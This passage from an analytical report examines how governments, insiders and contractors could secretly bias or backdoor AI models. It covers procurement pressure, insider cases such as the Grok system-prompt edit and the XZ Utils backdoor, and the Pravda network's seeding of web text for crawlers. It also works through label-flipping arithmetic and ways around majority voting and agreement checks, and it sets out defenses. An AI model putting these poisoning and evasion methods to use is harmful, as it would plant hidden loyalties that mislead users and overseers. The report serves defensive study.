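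M-26-04 lets vendors show how they manage bias in the model, the wider system or the application, so the cheapest way to comply is probably a special system prompt for government users. But companies also have reasons to change the model underlying all their products. A prompt may not remove a slant that training put into the parameters, companies that have to report bias scores will want to improve them, and training and testing a separate model for the government costs money. Changes to the shared model would also reach congressional offices, which M-26-04 doesn't cover but which, according to Dillingham and colleagues, largely use the same commercial products as the public.

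Purchasing can also change the answers officials get without altering any model. After the February announcements, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

### Specifications or leverage

Any customer may decide what it wants to buy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the department in Washington, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The terms are public, so companies can fight them. GSA dropped its license after companies objected, and Anthropic could explain its refusal to newspapers. A company under a secret order like Britain's to Apple could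 not legally do that.

Publishing a term helps less if nobody can tell what it requires. There is no agreed test for "ideological dogmas". The agency judges whether a model has violated the principles, and the vendor may lose its contract if the agency isn't satisfied. An official could overlook one company's slant and pursue another's. The treatment of Anthropic gives vendors a reason not to argue. Government contractors' associations told Lin that their members feared similar action without any findings or process, though they had received no threat themselves.

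Dillingham and colleagues think companies may go further and slant their models unasked, if they expect this to speed up approval or help them win contracts. They point out that firms in other heavily regulated industries have learned to anticipate what regulators want. The executive branch has plenty of influence over AI companies besides its contracts, since it also issues export licenses for chips and brings antitrust cases.

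The US government also employs the people best placed to discover a hidden loyalty. CAISI, the National Security Agency and agencies' own testers have good reason to look for a model that favors its developer or a foreign state, but Dillingham and colleagues argue that they have no such reason to look for one that favors the executive branch itself. M-26-04 has a similar gap. An agency can ask a vendor about any changes made to comply with another government's regulations, but no item on the list specifically covers changes that American officials requested.

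The argument rests on incentives, and Dillingham and colleagues don't point to any American official who has asked for a secret loyalty. Their precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court called that unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Elections offer some protection, since a new administration would want to know about a loyalty its predecessor had planted, but by then the model might have been advising officials for years.

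Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it until 1995. Until Congress has that team, they want independent researchers to audit the commercial models that both officials and the public use. If an official pressed a company to hide something in a model, the company could then warn him that the auditors would find it. The warning would be believable only if the auditors had the weights and training data, and M-26-04 discourages agencies from demanding the weights.

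## Employees recruited or acting alone: Twitter, Google, ByteDance and xAI

Contracts and legal orders work only on companies that want a government's money or fall under its laws. To change a model built elsewhere, a government may need someone who works at the lab. There is no public case of a state's agent altering an AI model from inside a lab. But Saudi Arabia has bribed an employee of a large technology company, an intern has disrupted the training of AI models, and someone has, without xAI's permission, changed what Grok told the public about politics.

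### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

The fullest account of the Twitter case is a December 2024 appeals court opinion, which the defense filed with the US Supreme Court (2025). Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Binasaker first asked for a verification badge for the prince's account, and passing on such requests was part of Abouammo's job.

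The two men met again in London that December. Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, and Binasaker then emailed him a dossier on it. Until February 2015, Abouammo repeatedly looked up the account in an internal tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. He sent two more payments of $100,000 each after Abouammo left Twitter in May.

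Abouammo had also introduced Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah. Alzabarah's job was to keep Twitter's hardware and software running, according to *Al-Ahmed v. Twitter, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), a ruling in a lawsuit by a Saudi dissident. Prosecutors accused him of accessing the personal information of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, Agence France-Presse reported. The day after Twitter confronted him, he left the country and resigned by email on the way, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He then went to work for the prince's foundation.

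Only Abouammo stood trial. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* quotes a prosecutor as saying the case showed that foreign governments "will bribe insiders" for user data. Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker, so they had no direct proof that he passed the data on. They relied on Twitter's records of his lookups, the timing of the payments, and an invoice he had forged at home while two FBI agents waited downstairs. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for forging the invoice because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect the foreign-agent conviction, as Raymond (2026) reported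 in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

Saudi Arabia wanted information and didn't need to change Twitter's product. But within a year it got help from two employees in quite different jobs, and one was a maintenance engineer who could look up dissidents even though his work gave him no reason to. The engineers who keep an AI lab's training computers running may have similarly broad access. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, said in 2022 that he believed Indian and Chinese agents had also infiltrated the company, according to Gizmodo, but nobody has proved this publicly.

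### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup during this period. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to his indictment, Google didn't question him about the uploads until December 2023, more than 18 months after the first.

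In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. But in June the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, as The Standard reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government", according to MLex's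 *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The best evidence linking Ding to the state was his application to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he said he would help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads. In September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

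In October, the State Department nevertheless sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government was involved, so the sanctions don't contradict the acquittal. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

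Since August, the case has been poor evidence that China plants agents in AI labs. But it shows that one engineer could keep taking a leading company's AI secrets for a long time before anyone stopped him. Changing a model requires more access than he needed to copy documents, because it takes permission to alter the model's data, code or parameters rather than just permission to read files.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

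An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, had enough access to interfere with training itself. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed him that August for maliciously disrupting a research team's training runs. In a later notice to staff, it said he had written and altered code to do this in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance denied rumors that he had interfered with 8,000 processors and cost it tens of millions of dollars, and said he had not affected Doubao or the company's commercial projects. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

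Almost everything known about the episode comes from ByteDance, which had reason to play down the damage. By its account this was only sabotage, but the episode suggests that a junior person can interfere with training for weeks. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so colleagues may spend a long time looking for a bug before they suspect a person. They would have even less reason to suspect anyone if the runs succeeded and the model merely favored someone.

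### An unauthorized edit to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. That day Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white people face systematic extermination. It did so in replies to posts about baseball, television and other subjects, and users noticed within hours.

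xAI announced the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. The company should have known about the weakness already. In February 2025, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said then that an employee had added it without asking anyone.

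The May edit is the clearest case of a planted political behavior in a major chatbot, because someone wrote an instruction to produce it. xAI has never publicly named the person or explained the motive. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often complained about the treatment of white people there, so some observers doubted that the person had acted alone. No public evidence shows whether they did, or connects the edit with a government. xAI could remove the behavior by restoring the old text.

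### The volunteer who took over XZ Utils

The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor started with no access and spent more than two years earning it. XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years, largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts complained that Collin was working too slowly and urged him to share control. Many investigators now think those accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin, who had mentioned problems with his mental health, gradually handed over responsibilities, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new releases.

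In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to one of his machines took about half a second longer than it should, investigated, and published a warning on March 29. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

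Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but many security specialists suspect a state was behind the operation because it took so much patience and skill. AI labs build their training systems partly from open-source software, so someone could use the same approach on a program a lab depends on. A recruit could also get a job at the lab and do good work for two years, which would probably satisfy most background checks.

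| Case | What the person did | Time before discovery | What exposed it | Link to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Looked up critics' personal data | Months for Alzabarah; the FBI questioned Abouammo over three years after he left | A warning to Twitter, then its access records | Proved in Abouammo's case |
| Google | Copied secret documents | More than 18 months | A later upload | Judge found too little evidence |
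| ByteDance | Disrupted training runs | Up to two months | ByteDance hasn't said | None known |
| xAI | Changed the system prompt | Hours | Grok's own answers | None known |
| XZ Utils | Published a backdoored release | Five weeks after the release | Slow logins | Suspected, unproven |

### What each kind of access allows

An employee who can edit pre-training data can add or remove documents, and knows how the lab filters its data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want labs to keep the details of their filters secret and to protect the filters from being altered to let harmful text through. But even an insider would find it hard to predict how a few documents among trillions of words will affect a model.

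Post-training data offers more control, since there is much less of it and someone on the team can test and adjust the result. A simple backdoor would leave its trigger written out in the examples, where a reviewer could find it. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about recent laboratory attacks such as Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. However, reviewing the data worked well against Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty attack.

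Someone who can alter a model's finished parameters could damage it by deleting or scrambling some of them, but developers can easily detect the sudden drop in performance because they save and test copies of the model throughout training. The greater danger is that someone replaces the whole model with a version trained elsewhere. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, argues that this could be much easier than a sophisticated data attack, because the substitute would never have gone through the lab's audit.

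### Records that would expose a change

A lab can detect a substituted model by signing its checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's parameters. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from each checkpoint, and changing even one parameter produces a different hash. The lab signs the hash of the version it has tested and approved, then regularly compares it with the hash of the model answering users. The same check could protect a system prompt.

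A signature proves only that the file is the one the lab approved. If somebody poisoned the data earlier, the lab will sign a poisoned model. Hashes also help little during training, because the parameters change at every step and the lab has no fixed value to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the parameters, the data used and the random numbers at each step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. Repeating the training run wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with it either, because two runs on the same data usually produce slightly different models even without tampering.

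They recommend storing the data where nobody can overwrite old files and logging every addition, deletion and filtering step. The log should record the source and date of each web document and which AI model, if any, wrote an example. Material from outside contractors needs the same records. An investigator who later found a strange preference in the model could look for the examples that caused it and find out who had added them. Labs can also test their filters by planting harmful samples that the filters should catch.

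Labs should also require a second person to approve any change to a dataset, a filter or the model in use. This rule works only if the software enforces it. xAI had a review process in May 2025, and somebody got around it. At XZ Utils, Jia Tan could publish releases without anyone else's approval, and the February 2024 package included a build script that was missing from the public source code. Routinely comparing the package with the source code might have exposed the backdoor before a slow login led Freund to it.

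These records are useful only if someone examines them. Twitter's system logged every time Abouammo looked up @mujtahidd, but the FBI did not question him until October 2018, more than three years after he left the company. The records also would not help much against an executive who approved a change under a secret legal order, because they would show a properly authorized update.

In January 2026 Forethought guessed that the leading labs audited their finished models but didn't reliably prevent substitution or keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of the measures they propose would slow research, which helps explain why companies haven't adopted them. Some could also create new risks. If a lab divides knowledge of its filters among separate teams to guard against spies, fewer people understand the whole system, and those few become more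 valuable for spies to recruit.

Banerjee expects attackers to hand the technical work to AI research systems, and he thinks this could make insiders easier to catch. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that attackers will have to instruct these systems in fairly plain language. A lab could then monitor its employees' conversations with the systems, which should be easier than understanding everything the systems do. This would help only if employees had no unmonitored way to instruct them.

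### How likely state insiders are

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders, including disgruntled employees and foreign recruits, "moderately likely" to attempt an attack on the integrity of AI models, but they consider states the most likely attackers. States have the money, a motive and a history of sabotaging nuclear programs and industrial control systems. The main deterrent is the diplomatic damage from getting caught. In a later essay, Banerjee predicts that several states will have secret access to insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research.

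Neither publication puts a probability on these judgments, and the public cases support them only in part. Saudi Arabia obtained help from inside Twitter for a watch and a few hundred thousand dollars. Access to a leading AI lab would be worth far more to a large intelligence service, so Banerjee's forecast about access is plausible. The public cases give less support for forecasts of state tampering. The people who disrupted ByteDance's training or edited Grok's instructions had no known connection with any state. Among the five cases, the XZ Utils backdoor is the only tampering that specialists widely suspect was the work of a state.

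Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they include only people who were found out, so a capable agent in an AI lab might never appear among them. Such an agent might also have no orders to change anything. A state can use stolen research immediately, whereas planting a behavior risks exposing the agent for a result that later training might erase.

The law may not deter insiders much. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Economic Espionage Act if a foreign government is involved, but Ding's case shows how hard it can be to prove that an employee meant to help one. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave him.

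Banerjee argues that a lab has to catch each attacker only once, because it can then fire the guilty researcher and other labs can refuse to hire him. He concedes that this works less well against states, and the Twitter case supports this. Abouammo left the company in May 2015, the same month that Binasaker met Alzabarah, who then began looking up @mujtahidd.

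## Contractors who label data and rate answers

A foreign government that wants to influence post-training could recruit a freelancer instead of someone on a lab's staff. AI companies pay outside vendors to write example answers and judge which of two answers is better. The vendors pass much of this work to freelancers, who may never meet anyone from the lab. Freelancers have far less access than engineers, but they are easier to recruit, and the lab trains its models on their work.

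### From the lab to the rater

The work often passes from the lab to a vendor, then through an online work platform to the individual rater. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Meta has hired raters through two such platforms, Alignerr and Outlier, the latter owned by the vendor Scale AI. Some of these raters told Business Insider that the conversations they reviewed contained users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. A spy could therefore want a rating job for access to this information, even with no plan to change the model.

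Surge AI, a San Francisco vendor whose customers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and only 110 employees in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*. It recruits freelancers through sites with other names, such as Data Annotation, which paid about $30 an hour, according to the magazine feature *Feeding the machine*. With so few employees, Surge can hardly know its raters personally.

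Early vendors mostly hired people in poorer countries for simple tasks. Scale AI's Remotasks site, for example, had many workers in Kenya and the Philippines. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes a shift toward well-paid experts and toward training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and gets feedback. Mercor, a startup that investors value at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and writers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An expert who decides how to score a whole set of tasks has more influence over the model than a rater who compares two answers at a time.

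### Where a state could get in

A government could order a vendor in its country to cooperate, even if the lab is in another country. It could also pay raters or tell its own people to apply for the work. North Korea has placed its IT workers in remote jobs on a large scale to earn money. An Arizona woman who was sentenced to prison in 2025 helped them use stolen American identities to get jobs at more than 300 US companies. An agent might also buy or steal the account of a rater who has already passed the vendor's tests, or hackers might break into the vendor's systems and change the data.

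There is no public evidence that any government has covertly altered labels or ratings in these ways. China compels its own companies to follow rules on data labeling, but it does so openly. Banerjee and Aarne name post-training data as one of the two main routes for an attack and list states among the possible attackers. However, their real-world example is Pliny the Liberator, who worked alone.

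### How comparisons become a reward

A rater typically sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices the lab trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, written r. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, use the standard formula, in which the chance that answer a beats answer b is the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

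P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap in a's favor grows. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chance matches the share of raters who chose a. If that share is p, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose answer a says that two countries claim the disputed island, and answer b says that it belongs to the ministry's country. If 90% of honest raters prefer a, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If someone then flips a quarter of the labels at random, answer a keeps 67.5 of its 90 percentage points and gains 2.5 of the 10 that went to b, so its share falls to 70%.

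| Labels flipped | Share that favors a | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.2 |
| A quarter | 70% | 0.85 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 30% | −0.85 |

The lab then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In theory, this multiplies the odds of a over b by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot initially gave both answers equally often and β were 0.1, even the reduced gap of 0.85 would make a almost 4,800 times as likely as b. Real training stops well short of that, but the calculation shows why a moderate number of flips may hardly change what users see. The attacker needs to make b score higher than a, which takes flipping more than half the labels on the island.

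That may still be very few labels. If 200 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons concern the island, flipping 150 of them reverses the preference on that subject but changes only 0.15% of the dataset, so the overall error rate would barely move. But the reward model also learns from related comparisons, such as those about other territorial disputes, so the attacker might need to flip more.

Some labs skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. DPO uses the same logistic formula as reward model training, so flipped labels shift the chatbot's behavior in the same direction.

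### Experiments with poisoned feedback

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) found training on human ratings "surprisingly robust" to mislabeled comparisons, perhaps because raters disagree so often that the method has to tolerate errors. *RLHFPoison* (2023) made a model write longer answers by flipping labels in an open dataset of 330,000 items. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) came closer to propaganda by using poisoned comparisons to make a model mention a chosen entity in a chosen tone, though the reward model had only three billion parameters. *SAFER* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO.

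Sanderson and colleagues tested whether poisoning two stages of post-training could plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoned example answers worked at first, but later training on clean comparisons brought the success rate close to zero. Flipping 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model also had little effect on its own. The backdoor worked when the researchers combined those flips with poisoning in 2% of the examples that taught the model to refuse. A lab that buys example answers from one vendor and ratings from another could test each batch separately and wrongly conclude that both were harmless.

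Sanderson and colleagues flipped 5% of all the comparisons, but only ones that contained the trigger, so nearly all the comparisons with the trigger favored the answer the attacker wanted, much like the 150 flips about the island. A political opinion with no such trigger may be harder to plant. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the comparisons favored answers with a negative stance toward AI. The attack succeeded on only 30% of new prompts with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all the poisoned comparisons, but they often didn't apply that preference to new questions.

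A vendor might be able to bias a model without falsifying any labels. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) left every rating truthful and changed only who rated which responses. In one setup, they used recorded safety ratings of chatbot responses to simulate 104 people who judged three responses each. An algorithm used people's past ratings to predict who would judge which responses strictly, then assigned the responses accordingly. Each person still had the same workload, and each response had the same number of raters. A model trained on those ratings flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past ratings. The other three setups, which also used recorded safety ratings, produced shifts of only five to nine percentage points, and one of these could have been due to chance.

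The models in that study only scored responses, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown. But a vendor under government pressure could send the island questions to raters whose past choices favored the ministry, without anyone having to lie. Liu and colleagues also tested a defense on ratings of hazards in traffic videos. They made some of the assignments by a public rule that ignored past ratings, which reduced how far the collector could push the scores.

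Labs can avoid human ratings where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Sanderson and colleagues excluded one such method, GRPO, from their experiments because rule-based rewards involve no labels to flip. No program can determine who owns the island, so people or other models still have to judge answers about it.

### What Scale AI and Mercor exposed

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was running confidential projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs that anyone with a link could open. Reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Other files listed the names and private email addresses of thousands of workers, the New York Post (2025) reported. One spreadsheet, titled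 "Good and Bad Folks", labeled dozens of people "high quality" or "cheating", and other documents recorded pay disputes.

This list would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for contractors to recruit. Some of the files were also editable. If someone had changed the instructions in one of them, honest raters might have followed the new version, and checks for dishonest raters would not have caught the problem. None of the reports says that anyone did this.

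The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, open-source software that connects applications to AI models. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in it that collected passwords and other credentials. Developers found and removed the code within hours, but Mercor confirmed that it was among thousands of companies affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to contain internal Slack data, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

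Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. A class action covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The gang's claim about the size of the theft remains unconfirmed, and the reports describe stolen data but mention no altered data. The security firm Halborn (2026) pointed out that someone who knows how OpenAI collects training data could poison it more effectively. A lab's instructions and checks would be especially useful to an attacker, since they show what a false rating has to look like to pass.

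### What quality checks catch

Vendors commonly catch bots and careless workers by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, giving the same comparison to several people, and looking for raters who work implausibly fast. OpenAI once selected raters who tended to agree with one another, and they agreed 76% of the time. Anthropic's raters agreed 63% of the time, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Labs need these checks. Before founding Surge, Edwin Chen worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where he was dismayed by how much mislabeled data vendors delivered.

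The checks work less well against someone who rates everything honestly except questions about the island. Majority voting helps only if few of the raters on that subject work for the ministry. Suppose three people judge each comparison, 90% of honest raters prefer answer a, and the ministry's raters always choose b. If a tenth of the raters work for the ministry, the majority still picks a in about 91% of comparisons. If half do, the majority picks a in only about 43%, and the reward model learns to prefer b. The ministry might need only a dozen agents to make up half of the raters who know the island's language and history, far fewer than it would need to make up half of a vendor's whole workforce.

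Disagreement among raters can be a clue to tampering. In the earlier example, two honest raters would agree 82% of the time, and flipping a quarter of the labels at random would reduce this to 58%. A lab that tracked agreement by subject could notice the drop, but it might blame a contentious topic, because 58% is not far below the agreement rate Anthropic found in ordinary work. If the ministry's raters handled almost all the island questions, agreement would be high, which would look reassuring.

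Some defenses work on the finished dataset instead. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) trims or reweights comparisons and calculates limits on how much a given number of flipped labels can distort training, though trimming itself introduces some bias. A simpler precaution would be to have a second, unrelated vendor rate a sample of the politically sensitive comparisons. That would expose a slant at one vendor, provided the second didn't recruit the same freelancers.

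### American data for Chinese developers

American vendors also work for Chinese labs. A November 20, 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites a Forbes estimate that these sales total about $500 million a year but does not present it as confirmed.

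The estimate, which covers the six largest Chinese labs' spending on American labeling firms, is secondhand. Two data-labeling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes and said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). On November 11, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to such work, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, with evidence of varying strength. It said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor has published a guide describing how training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists raised the model's score on a separate test from 16% to 27%. The guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.

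Critics in Washington mostly object that the vendors are helping a competitor. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) complains that policymakers restricted chips while ignoring data, and argues that existing law could stop the sales. Representative Michael McCaul has warned vendors to give up their Chinese customers if they want US government contracts. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (Global Times, 2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, replied that one of the vendors earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China.

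The same trade could give the US government a way to plant behaviors in Chinese models. An agency could ask an American vendor to tamper with the data it sells to a Chinese lab, much as the CIA used Crypto AG to sell rigged machines to foreign governments. There is no public evidence that any agency has tried this. If McCaul succeeds in stopping the vendors from selling to Chinese labs, American agencies will lose that opportunity.

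## The Pravda network: web pages meant for crawlers

A government with nobody inside a lab or its vendors can still publish web pages and hope that an AI model learns from them. Many researchers think this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The network is separate from the older site Pravda.ru.

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 after finding five sites. It named TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as the administrator, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted 97 distinct sites in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Most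 targeted particular countries, while others targeted NATO, speakers of a particular language, or followers of leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. The sites publish only copied articles, which software takes from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates and posts across the network. As a result, the sites for North Korea and Syria have carried identical pages.

The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network was publishing 3.6 million articles a year. It counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the total up to 97 sites and a full year. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and many others report this estimate as the number of articles published in 2024. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample. But the sample left out the site aimed at the United States,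 which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together, so the group considers its estimate too low. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), a later NewsGuard report, put the output for 2025 at 6.3 million articles and the number of active sites at nearly 300.

### Why researchers think machines are the audience

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. By comparison, the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, gets about 14.4 million visitors a month. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its working accounts on X all followed one another. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped the text, and scrolling sometimes failed. Many pages spelled BRICS, the group of countries that includes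 Brazil and Russia, as "BRIKS", a mistake that comes from machine-translating Russian.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience was the crawlers that build search indexes and the programs that collect training text. It named the technique "LLM grooming", after large language models. The operators also used search engine optimization, designing pages to rank higher in search results. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network spreads some of Dougan's false stories, but NewsGuard doesn't say that he runs it.

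These clues make the theory plausible but don't prove it. The American Sunlight Project suggests two other motives, which could coexist with the first. The operators may want to saturate the web so that Wikipedia editors and other publishers pick up the material, or to make claims more believable by having readers meet them in several places. Search engine optimization would serve either purpose. The group also argues that the network appeared in February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT, but NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. A contractor paid per article might also build much the same sites. No public order, contract or internal message shows what the operators intended, so the case for intent is much weaker than with Crypto AG or Dual_EC.

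### Training data and live search

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer through training or through search. In the first case, a new model learns from the page during pre-training. This takes months, and the resulting answer contains no link to show where an idea came from. In the second, the chatbot searches for pages after the user asks a question, reads a few of them and uses them to write its answer. A page can affect answers this way within hours of being published, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

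A company can immediately block a website from its chatbot's searches, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the site. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, argues that the company would have to retrain the model from scratch to do that. Further training might suppress the unwanted answers more cheaply, though the model could still retain what it learned.

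Reports about the Pravda network often fail to distinguish between training data and search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, attributes NewsGuard's results to training data. But in one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cites a Pravda article from February 20, 2025, about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly burning an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on March 6. No lab could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching.

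Other NewsGuard tests also suggest that search matters more. Mezha reported that by August 2025, chatbots were repeating false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's tests, up from 18% a year earlier. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard said that chatbots used to decline some questions or warn that their information was out of date, but now answered those questions from live search results.

### NewsGuard's audit and the Harvard reply

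For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard picked 15 false claims that the network had spread and tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It asked about each claim in three ways. In an "innocent" prompt it asked whether the claim was true, in a "leading" prompt it treated the claim as true and asked for details, and in a "malign" prompt it tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the false claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

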